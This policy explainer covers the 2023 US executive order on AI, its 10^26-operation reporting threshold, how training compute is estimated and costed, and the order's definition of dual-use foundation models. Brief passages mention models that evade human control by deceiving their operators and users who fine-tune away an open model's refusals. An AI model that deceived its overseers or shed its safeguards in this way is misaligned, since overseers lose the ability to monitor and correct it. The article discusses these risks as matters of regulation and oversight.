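# The 10^26-operation threshold and the definition of dual-use foundation models in the 2023 US executive order on AI

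## The 2023 order, its reporting duty and the meaning of training compute

Executive Order 14110 was a presidential directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, on subjects ranging from skilled-worker visas to the labelling of AI-generated images. One short part, section 4.2, required private companies building the most powerful AI models to tell the government what they were building, how they were protecting it and what their safety tests had found.

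The order called these models "dual-use foundation models" and defined them by what they could do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Until the Department of Commerce set its own criteria, the order required companies to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. People have argued ever since about whether a government can use a count of calculations to identify which models to worry about.

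The main dates are these:

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the order.
- 26 January 2024: Commerce sends companies a mandatory survey.
- 11 September 2024: Commerce publishes a proposed rule that would make the reports quarterly.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order.

### What companies had to report

Before the order, the administration had persuaded fifteen leading companies to make voluntary commitments on safe development, according to *Biden AI Exec Order* (2023), a White House fact sheet from the day of the signing. Section 4.2(a), by contrast, was compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president act to keep US industry able to supply the national defence and, for that purpose, demand information from companies.

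The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. The duty fell on any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showing an intent to develop one, and it was a continuing duty. The reports had to cover:

- work under way or planned on training such a model, including the physical and cyber security around the training process;
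- who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and what measures protected them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output for a given input. Training produces them, and they can be stored in a computer file. Anyone who copies that file can run the model on other machines, outside the developer's monitoring, and can train it further for other purposes. Someone other than the owner can therefore possess the weights, and the order required reports on both ownership and possession.

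Red-teaming is a structured search for a system's flaws, in which the testers play the adversary and try to draw out harmful outputs or behaviour that nobody foresaw. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, 270 days to produce guidelines for such tests, three times as long as Commerce had to begin collecting reports. For the interval, the order itself named the subjects. Companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on:

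- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits, the programs that take advantage of them;
- the use of software or tools to influence "real or virtual events";
- the possibility that the model could replicate itself or spread.

The item about events is so broad that, read literally, it covers a model that books a restaurant table. The word "any" limited the interim duty to tests that a company had chosen to run, so a company that had run none had no results to send. Section 4.2(a) required companies to provide information but did not give the government power to halt a training run or hold back a release.

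The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster (a group of networked machines) to report its existence, location and total computing power. A separate provision, based on a different statute, directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that ran the collection, gave the fullest explanation of its purpose in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The reasons concern military supply, in keeping with the programme's basis in the Defense Production Act. BIS wanted to know how many US companies were making such models, so that the government could decide whether to stimulate more of the work. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, where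 a failure could injure or kill, and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them. Finally, it wanted warning of what foreign adversaries or non-state actors might do with the models, including developing weapons. A threshold that works well for counting the leading developers could still be a poor guide to which models would help someone build a weapon.

### Whether companies reported in 2024

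Some public records describe the duty to report without showing whether any company did. BIS issued its survey two days before the order's deadline to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers "now must share" their safety test results.

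Better evidence came in the autumn, when BIS wrote in its proposed rule in the Federal Register that it had "collected information responsive to the requirements" of section 4.2(a) through the survey. Under the proposed rule, companies that had already submitted complete answers would have to report only additions and changes. BIS's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), used the milder term "pilot survey", but the rule makes clear that answering was mandatory. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, also said that Commerce had already received initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers.

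The government was more specific on the order's first anniversary. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) and the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* both state that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they possessed. Both documents use the same wording for this claim, so they amount to one statement by an administration with an interest in showing results.

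Industry comments suggest that at least some companies had already filled in the survey. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, sent BIS its comments on the proposed rule in October 2024. It asked for changes to the survey's questions on performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators and "pausing" development. It also objected to the agency's estimate that the work would take each company about 333 hours a year, because its members' experience pointed to considerably more (SIIA, 2024).

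So companies did report in 2024, but the public does not know which ones, how many or what they wrote, because the Defense Production Act bars publication of such answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the reporting thresholds for models and clusters combined.

The duty covered plans and computing clusters as well as finished models, so a company could have a great deal to report without having yet trained a model above the threshold. This mostly explains why there is evidence of reports despite the figure of zero and despite BIS's judgment, in the Federal Register, that the computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The red-team results are harder to explain. They may have concerned models that were still in development, or models below the threshold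 that companies chose to include, but the published documents do not show which.

The reporting never became routine. The proposed rule was still unfinished in December 2024, when lawyers at Covington & Burling expected the incoming administration to halt it. Trump revoked the order on the day he took office, six days short of a year after the survey went out. The order was one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A Trump order of June 2026 asks developers of advanced models to let the government examine the models before wider release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that review as voluntary.

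### Parameters, training and operations

The order counted the operations a computer performs to train a model. A large language model is a very long formula. The computer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then multiplies and adds its way through the formula to produce a probability for each token that might come next. The adjustable numbers in the formula are the model's parameters. For practical purposes, these are the same as the weights that companies had to report on, and the order defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model".

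The parameters start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. During training, the computer takes a batch of text, predicts each next token, and measures how far the predictions were from the actual tokens. It then works backwards through the formula to find which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps with each batch, and a large model goes through trillions of tokens this way.

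Training compute is the total number of operations, such as multiplications and additions, needed to train a model. The order counted integer operations and floating-point operations alike. Integer operations use whole numbers. Floating-point operations (FLOP) use numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, much as scientists write 3.8 × 10^25.

Nobody has to count them one at a time. A rule of thumb gives the total closely enough for most purposes:

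training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the two halves of the procedure. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. (BIS's proposed rule counts them the same way.) Working backwards adds about four more, because the computer must do two calculations of that size, one to carry the error back to the earlier parts of the formula and another to find the correction for the parameter itself. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on curating multilingual training data, uses this formula for training compute to compare about a dozen openly available models and calls it the "standard approximation".

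Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, fell below the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta trained the model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameter count by the token count and then by six gives 3.79 × 10^25 operations. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training budget as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is about 2.6 times that amount, so Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach it.

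The rule also works for older models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, tokens and training compute for several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The table shows these alongside Llama and Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The figures for Qwen3-1.7B come from *UberWeb*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
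|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 | 0.5% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |

A model's size and the compute used to train it are different things. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took slightly more compute because DeepMind trained it on four times as much text. Qwen3-1.7B took more compute than GPT-3 with about a hundredth of the parameters. The difference matters for the order because its definition of a dual-use foundation model included a minimum number of parameters, while its interim threshold counted only operations.

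In a mixture-of-experts model, a common design, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the formula should use the number active for each token, as *UberWeb* does. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token counts as a 40-billion-parameter model, which makes the estimate a tenth of what the full count would give.

### Totals and speeds

FLOP, the total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine performs each second. The order's threshold for models was a total of 10^26 operations, and its threshold for computing clusters was a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running continuously at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters spend much of their time waiting for data to move between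 chips, so they run below their maximum speed. At 40 per cent of the maximum, the same job would take 29 days.

One can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they actually achieved. This is useful when the number of chips and the length of the run are easier to find out than the number of tokens. The European Commission, whose own AI rules also use compute thresholds, gave examples of both methods in guidelines of July 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In one example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, as the rule of thumb predicts. In another, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s takes 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that each chip averaged nearly 5 × 10^14 operations per second.

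The methods can give different totals, and in early 2024 companies had no common one. SIIA told BIS that each way of calculating compute had its own tradeoffs and asked the agency for a consistent baseline. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, had by then agreed on a proposed set of principles for the calculation, but only after the survey had gone out. Any totals in the companies' first answers may therefore not have been comparable.

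## How the order defined a dual-use foundation model

Section 3(k) of the order defined a dual-use foundation model in five parts. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), an AI model qualified if:

- it learned from "broad data";
- its training "generally" relied on self-supervision;
- it "contains" tens of billions of parameters or more;
- people can use it in a "wide range of contexts";
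- it performs at a high level, or "could be easily modified" to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, including economic security, or public health or safety.

A model had to satisfy every part of the definition. No part refers to training compute, although compute determined who had to report. The thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations appear in section 4.2(b), and they cover a different set of models than the definition does.

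### The clauses of section 3(k)

The order does not define "broad data". The phrase plainly fits a language model trained on much of the public web, but not a model trained only on chest X-rays. Whether it fits a model trained only on computer code is debatable.

Self-supervision is training in which the correct answers come from the data itself rather than from human labels. In next-token prediction, for example, the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. The word "generally" in the order's definition makes self-supervision a typical feature rather than a strict requirement, so a developer could not avoid the definition by paying people to label its data.

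The definition's only number, "tens of billions" of parameters, is imprecise because it could start at ten billion or at twenty. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration took the lower figure in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which gives foundation models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of models outside the definition. The word "contains" in the parameter clause suggests that every parameter counts, including those in a mixture-of-experts model that are not used to process a particular token.

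The "wide range of contexts" clause concerns what people can do with the model and is separate from the requirement that it be trained on "broad data". For example, a model trained on broad data could still be useful only for filtering spam.

Most of the difficulty lies in the clause about dangerous tasks. The order gave three examples of how a model might perform them:

- by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
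- by enabling powerful cyberattacks, through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- by permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The weapons example concerns novices, so a model that only speeds up a trained virologist's work does not fit it. Such a model could still fall under the definition's general wording, because "such as by" makes the list of examples open-ended. The example about human control does not require a human attacker, and can cover a model that conceals what it is doing from the people who run it. The order did not specify how high the performance or how serious the risk had to be, so two experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model qualified.

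Under the definition's final sentence, a model qualifies even if users receive it with "technical safeguards" meant to stop them from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. A chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents is still covered if the underlying model could give useful answers. This fits the duty to report on the security of weights, since someone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

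### "Foundation model", "dual-use" and neighbouring terms

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions of AI, traces the term "foundation model" to a 2021 paper from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The Stanford researchers used it for any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to many further tasks. The order kept nearly all of this definition but dropped "at scale" and added a minimum number of parameters and the clause about dangerous tasks, although the Stanford term does not imply danger.

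The term "dual-use" comes from export control. BIS, the agency that collected the companies' reports, also administers the US export regulations. These cover what Locke Lord's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* calls "dual use goods", which are goods and technologies with both commercial and military potential. Almost any capable language model is dual-use in that sense. The order's definition is narrower because it requires high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk.

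In a chapter on the order in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, Ranjit Singh compares it with older controls on nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. Under those controls, possession of certain materials marked an activity as worth watching, and Singh argues that the order treated large amounts of compute similarly. The analogy is weaker for the models themselves, since weights are far easier to copy than uranium and far harder to track. Singh also points out that the definition's examples of dual use omit surveillance, repression, mass persuasion and discrimination, all of which are harmful uses of general-purpose AI. Rights and labour groups objected to these omissions, while organisations concerned with catastrophic risks welcomed the definition.

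People often treated "frontier model" as a synonym for "dual-use foundation model". *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes dual-use models as "often colloquially called 'frontier AI'". But a frontier model is ordinarily one of the most advanced of its time, whereas a dual-use foundation model remains one for as long as it can perform the dangerous tasks, even after better models appear. Some later laws have given "frontier model" a meaning of its own. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses it for a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump's order of June 2026 refers to a "covered frontier model", a designation that, according to Marotta's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, is classified.

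The order defined "generative AI" as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic content such as text, images or sound. A large language model can be both generative AI and a dual-use foundation model, but a small image generator meets only the first definition and falls well short of the second.

### Capability in the definition, compute in the reporting duty

Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Department to set "technical conditions" for the models subject to the reporting duty, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it did so, interim conditions applied to "any model" trained with more than the stated amount of compute. These conditions did not set a minimum number of parameters, require the model to be general, or mention dangerous tasks.

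Pairing a broad definition with a precise rule is normal in US law. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that Congress usually defines a key term, and an agency then writes regulations concrete enough for people to know whether they are covered. The order had a similar structure, except that the president defined the term. Normally, though, the precise rule covers a subset of what the definition covers, whereas the order's interim conditions could miss a model that met the definition and include one that did not.

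The better reading is that a company had to report on any model that crossed a threshold, even if it was not a dual-use foundation model. Requiring both tests would remove the mismatch, but it fits the text poorly. "Any model" is an odd way to write "any dual-use foundation model". The biological threshold would also have covered very few models, because a model trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences will seldom count as both trained on broad data and useful across a wide range of contexts.

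BIS's proposed rule of September 2024 contains both readings. In the introduction, BIS says it intends the requirements to apply to dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions. Its request for comments likewise refers to a "dual-use foundation model training run" above 10^26 operations. But the regulation itself, which would have bound companies, covers "any AI model training run" of that size. A company would have had to notify BIS of the run, and BIS would have replied with questions about the company's dual-use foundation models. A company whose model was harmless would still have had to send the notice, but might have had little to report in its answers.

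The order treated the link between compute and capability differently in its provisions on cloud companies and their foreign customers. Until Commerce decided otherwise, a model counted as potentially useful to hostile hackers if training it took more than 10^26 operations on a sufficiently powerful cluster. This created a legal presumption that such a model might be dangerous. Section 4.2(b) made compute the trigger for reporting but included no presumption that models above the threshold met the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

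### Why the duty covered "potential" models

The word "potential" made the reporting duty apply before anyone could know whether a model met the definition. Without it, a company could have finished training, tested the model and reported only if the tests revealed a dangerous ability. By then, the government would have learned nothing about how the company had protected the model's weights during training. A company might also have avoided reporting by not testing.

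Before training, a developer has a design, a dataset and a set of random parameters. It has no model that can attempt a dangerous task, so it can only forecast. The US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, gave advice on how to do this in its draft guidance NIST AI 800-1. The first draft, U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), recommends four steps:

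1. Find similar models whose dangerous capabilities somebody has already measured.
2. Estimate how the planned model will perform in comparison.
3. Judge how uncertain the estimate is, given the differences between the models and the quality of the earlier tests.
4. If the forecast is uncertain and the risk could be significant, consider measuring capabilities at intervals during development.

This is sensible advice for a company planning its own precautions, but it would make a poor legal boundary because two honest developers could make different forecasts for the same design. The same draft warns that compute, data and parameter counts are imprecise guides, and that their relationship to any particular risk is uncertain.

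Some abilities also seem to arrive abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that during the development of GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that scores rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Other researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. The article replies that all-or-nothing scores are often the relevant ones. For example, a developer forecasting whether a model will produce a working exploit has limited interest in one that nearly works.

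Compute is much easier to know in advance. A company that plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens can multiply the two figures together and then by six to find that the run will take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

The order's wording was inconsistent. The reporting duty fell on developers of "potential" models, but the list of what they had to report refers only to "dual-use foundation models", and the interim conditions cover any model that "was trained" with enough compute. Read literally, the past tense would exclude a model still in training, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to report plans. BIS resolved this in its proposed rule by covering training runs that a company planned to carry out within six months.

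### Five hard cases

The hypothetical models in this table show where the definition and the interim conditions part company.

| Model | Meets the definition? | Exceeds an interim threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A language model with 7 billion parameters that can guide a novice through making a pathogen | No | No |
| A protein model with one narrow use | No | Yes, if training took more than 10^23 operations |
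| A weather model trained with more than 10^26 operations | No | Yes |
| A large open-weight language model with a dangerous skill and refusals that users can train away | Yes | Only if training took more than 10^26 operations |
| A large language model that is dangerous only with added tools | Probably | Only if training took more than 10^26 operations |

The 7-billion-parameter model is the most awkward case for the order because it can do what the weapons example describes but has too few parameters to meet the definition. It would also fall far below the general compute threshold. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, would take 6.3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.6 per cent of 10^26.

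If the protein model only predicts how tightly an antibody binds to its target, it falls outside the definition, because it has a single use and its training data, a collection of every known protein, is broad only within biology. The lower threshold can still apply to it. With 7 billion parameters, it would pass 10^23 operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens of sequence data. A language model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary text, would not trigger the reporting requirement.

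The weather model is neither broad nor dangerous enough to meet the definition, but its developer would still have had to report because the interim conditions applied to "any model". This error would create some paperwork for a company that can afford an extremely expensive training run, and take up some of the officials' time. Missing the 7-billion-parameter model could do much more harm.

Under the safeguards sentence, the open-weight model meets the definition despite its refusals, because the skill is still in its weights. NTIA's report explains that hostile users can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data) and can then distribute the altered version freely. The definition would apply equally to a closed model with the same skill, although outsiders would find the refusals harder to remove. Such a model may still be exempt from the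 reporting duty if it was trained with too little compute. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, is far above the parameter minimum but below the compute threshold, so a dangerous skill would have brought it within the definition without requiring Meta to report on it.

It is unclear whether the definition covered a model that cannot break into anything by itself but becomes a competent attacker once someone connects it to a vulnerability scanner and a machine on which it can run code. The order distinguished an "AI model", which is one component, from an "AI system", which includes the surrounding software. Connecting a scanner changes the system but not the model's weights, so on a strict reading nobody has "modified" the model. The wider reading, which counts adding tools as modification, is more convincing. The order's own example of a dangerous cyber ability is "automated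 vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and a model that can only write text cannot exploit a target until somebody gives it a way to act. However, if the danger came entirely from a powerful scanner, it would be strange to attribute it to the model.

California's later law, SB 53, has a similar problem. Miranda Bogen, in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, notes that the law's definitions may not cover the software around a model, such as scaffolding, the programs that let the model plan and act in several steps.

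### How NTIA and NIST used the definition

Two agencies had to apply the term outside the reporting duty, and both found the danger clause hard to keep in view.

The order directed NTIA to advise the president on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. NTIA received 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024. The report reproduces the definition in full and then treats "foundation model" as a synonym for "dual-use foundation model". It acknowledges that other people use the shorter term without the parameter minimum. It also acknowledges that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities, which is inconsistent with treating the two terms as synonyms.

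NTIA describes Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, as a dual-use foundation model. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, which meets the definition's size requirement on any reading, but the passage is about how Mistral distributed the weights through a file-sharing network and gives no evidence that the model was good at anything dangerous. If NTIA applied the definition correctly, the interim conditions did not cover some dual-use foundation models already in circulation, since BIS judged two months later that few if any models in use exceeded the general threshold. More likely, NTIA was using the term loosely for any large general-purpose model.

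The report's main conclusion was that the evidence could not definitively show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It was assessing marginal risk, the additional risk from releasing the weights compared with closed models and other existing technology. A model that met the definition, and so performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, could still add little to what an attacker could already do.

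The US AI Safety Institute also had trouble with the terms "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model". The glossary in the first draft of its guidelines defines "foundation model" using the order's first four clauses, including the parameter minimum, and adds the clause on danger to define "dual-use foundation model". Yet the draft's first sentence shortens "dual-use foundation models" to "foundation models" for the rest of the document. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), resolves the conflict by merging the two entries "for the purposes of these guidelines only".

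Both drafts also extend the order's list of harms to include generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of real people. The order allows for this because it introduces its examples with the open-ended phrase "such as by". But the parameter minimum excludes smaller models, and a note in the first draft acknowledges that specialised models of this size, "such as some generative image models", can also do harm.

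The order's third example, evasion of human control, received much less attention. The guidance addresses people who deliberately misuse a model, which is a different problem from a model that deceives its own operators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, raised this in *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) and called for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The second draft of the guidance still excluded accidental harms, and its introduction no longer listed "deception and obfuscation" among the misuse scenarios.

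The guidance was voluntary, so a company unsure whether its model met the definition could follow it anyway. The second draft was open for comment until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Trump had revoked the order, from which the draft took its central term, nearly eight weeks before that date.

### Objections to the parameter minimum and "easily modified"

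Parameter count is a poor measure of what a model can do, because a small model trained for a long time on good data can outperform a larger, older one. The definition already required high performance at dangerous tasks, so the only additional models its parameter minimum could exclude were small, dangerous ones.

The parameter minimum let university groups and small companies see quickly, without expensive tests for weapons-related abilities, that the definition did not cover them. Singh sees the definition as aimed at catastrophic scenarios rather than at harmful AI in general, which would make some omissions acceptable. The minimum also had no effect on who reported to Commerce, because the interim reporting conditions did not include it. Its practical drawback was that it limited which models NTIA and the AI Safety Institute studied or advised on. SB 53's definition of a foundation model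 has no such minimum.

"Easily modified", by contrast, could cover too much. The order did not specify who would modify the model, with what expertise or at what cost. NTIA observed that customising an existing model takes far less skill, money and compute than training one from scratch, and expected the gap to widen. But if "easily" means with few resources compared with the original training, even very large modifications to the largest models could qualify. Few people would call a modification easy if it took 10^24 operations, about three times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, yet that is only 1 per cent of 10^26.

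Without the words "could be easily modified to exhibit," a developer could have used a little extra training to suppress a dangerous skill, shown that the model now failed the relevant tests, and declared it outside the definition, even though someone who bought or stole the model could quickly restore the skill. The definition separately includes models whose safeguards try to stop users from exploiting a dangerous capability, but a developer could argue that this provision did not apply because its model no longer had the capability.

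The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 offers a workable way to apply the phrase. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to get the best performance they can from a model through prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and then to allow for any difference between their own resources and those of a likely attacker. On this reading, "easily" means within reach of a plausible attacker. The approach also supports counting common tools when deciding whether a model is dangerous. It still depends on a judgement about attackers, and an evaluator's failure to bring out a skill does not prove that a more determined group would fail. Commenting on the first draft, SIIA asked the institute to acknowledge the limits of methods for measuring misuse risk, and to label its recommendations "aspirational" wherever it could not give technical guidance on carrying them out.

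## What the 10^26 threshold counted and why it was set there

Deciding whether a model met the definition in section 3(k) required judgement, but the interim conditions were supposed to require only arithmetic. Section 4.2(b) of the order, published in the Federal Register, set thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations for models and a separate threshold for computing clusters. Owners had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI if its machines were in a single datacenter and connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second.

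Developers train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging their corrections to the parameters, so a slow network leaves chips idle. The network condition therefore helped distinguish clusters that could train one large model from ordinary data centres whose servers do unrelated jobs. The order used the phrase "transitively connected", so two machines counted as connected even if they could reach each other only through a third.

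The conditions for models and clusters applied independently. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report it regardless of how fast the machines were or where they were located. The owner of a large enough cluster had to report it even if nobody had trained anything on it yet.

The order also used 10^26 in its test for foreign customers of US cloud companies. A model met this test only if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that satisfied the conditions on speed, network and location. A foreign company that divided a run between two distant data centres would therefore have fallen outside the presumption, while a US company doing the same would still have had to report under section 4.2(b).

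The trade news site CIO Dive and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* both misreported the threshold as a speed, 10^26 operations per second, rather than a total. That speed is a million times the one at which the order required owners to report a computing cluster.

### Which calculations counted

The order defines a floating-point operation as any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, and an integer operation in the same way for whole numbers. It does not explain why it counts both. The most likely reason is to stop developers from lowering their totals by moving part of the training into integer arithmetic. Large language models in 2023 were trained almost entirely with floating-point arithmetic, so counting integer operations probably changed few companies' totals.

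Taken literally, the definitions are far too broad. They would include the integer operations a computer uses to keep track of where it has stored things and how many batches it has processed. They would even include copying a number, because an "assignment" is the act of storing a value. Companies leave all of this out of their estimates. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token covers only the multiplications and additions inside the model, and nothing suggests that Commerce wanted companies to count more than that.

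It was harder to decide which multiplications and additions belonged to a given model. The order says nothing about several common situations.

Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 10^25. The model's training has now taken 1.05 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has performed that many. The order's phrase "any model that was trained using" the stated quantity most naturally refers to all of a model's training, which would make the second company responsible for a total that came mostly from the first. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had already described this problem. It suggested minimal requirements on releasing the weights of models that fell short of a threshold by a factor of ten or a hundred.

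**Synthetic data.** Developers often train a model on text that another model has written. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^23 operations. If Llama 3.1 405B writes all of those tokens, that takes about 8.1 × 10^24 more, at two operations per parameter for each token. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for limits on AI development, would add the compute used to train the larger model to the compute used to train the small one, for a total of about 3.85 × 10^25 operations, or 80 times the figure for the small model's own training.

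Broken chips, software bugs and other problems during a training run can force the developer to restart from an earlier saved copy of the model. The discarded calculations used computing power, but it is debatable whether they trained the model. The same question applies to the smaller trial runs that developers do first.

To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results and recalculate them when working backwards through the model. The chips then perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Estimates based on chip-hours usually include this repeated work, unlike estimates based on parameters and tokens.

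A computer can store each number in 8, 16 or 32 bits (binary digits). Using fewer bits makes the number less precise and the calculation faster. The order counts an 8-bit operation and a 32-bit operation equally, although the 32-bit operation does more work.

Failed runs and repeated calculations could decide whether a company near the threshold had to report. For example, a model's parameters and tokens might imply 6 × 10^25 operations, but repeating some calculations to save memory could raise the number performed to 8 × 10^25. If failed attempts added another 50%, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. These additions don't matter for a model far below the threshold. Synthetic data can have a much larger effect, although the small model in the example still falls well short of 10^26 however the operations are counted.

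AI companies raised the counting problem themselves. *The Limits of Thresholds*, from Cohere's research arm, lists uncertainty about how to calculate operations among the drawbacks of compute thresholds. The objection is fair but minor. Tax law has to settle similar questions, such as which year an expense belongs to, and a page of instructions from Commerce could have settled most of the questions about counting operations.

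### How long 10^26 operations take and what they cost

Eight billion people each doing one calculation per second would need about 400 million years to do 10^26 calculations. A cluster at the order's speed threshold could do them in under 12 days.

The Nvidia H100 was the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. With 16-bit numbers, its maximum speed is close to 10^15 operations per second. If a developer achieves 40 per cent of that, the sum is:

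- useful speed of one chip: 0.4 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^14 operations per second;
- time on one chip: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds;
- in hours: 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

Reaching 10^26 operations would take nearly five months with 20,000 such chips, or 29 days with 100,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, arrived at half that figure in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* in 2024. He used the same price and the same 40 per cent efficiency, but assumed 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast. This came to 34.7 million chip-hours and $69 million. He then multiplied the cost by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and "general screwups", bringing it to $104 million. He also worked out the cost on the A100, Nvidia's previous chip, assuming 60 per cent efficiency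 and 80 cents an hour. The last column of the table applies his multiplier to every row.

| Chip and number format | Chip-hours | Compute cost | With 50% for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit (Clark) | 34.7 million | $69 million | $104 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 69 million | $139 million | $208 million |
| A100, 16-bit (Clark) | 148 million | $119 million | $178 million |

*Frontier AI Regulation* had put the cost of 10^26 operations at "nearly or more than $100 million in compute alone", which fits all three rows. None of these figures includes salaries, data or the experiments that come before the main run. In 2023 and 2024, a company had to spend roughly $70 million to $210 million on computing to reach the threshold. The price per operation falls as chips improve, so the threshold becomes cheaper to reach each year.

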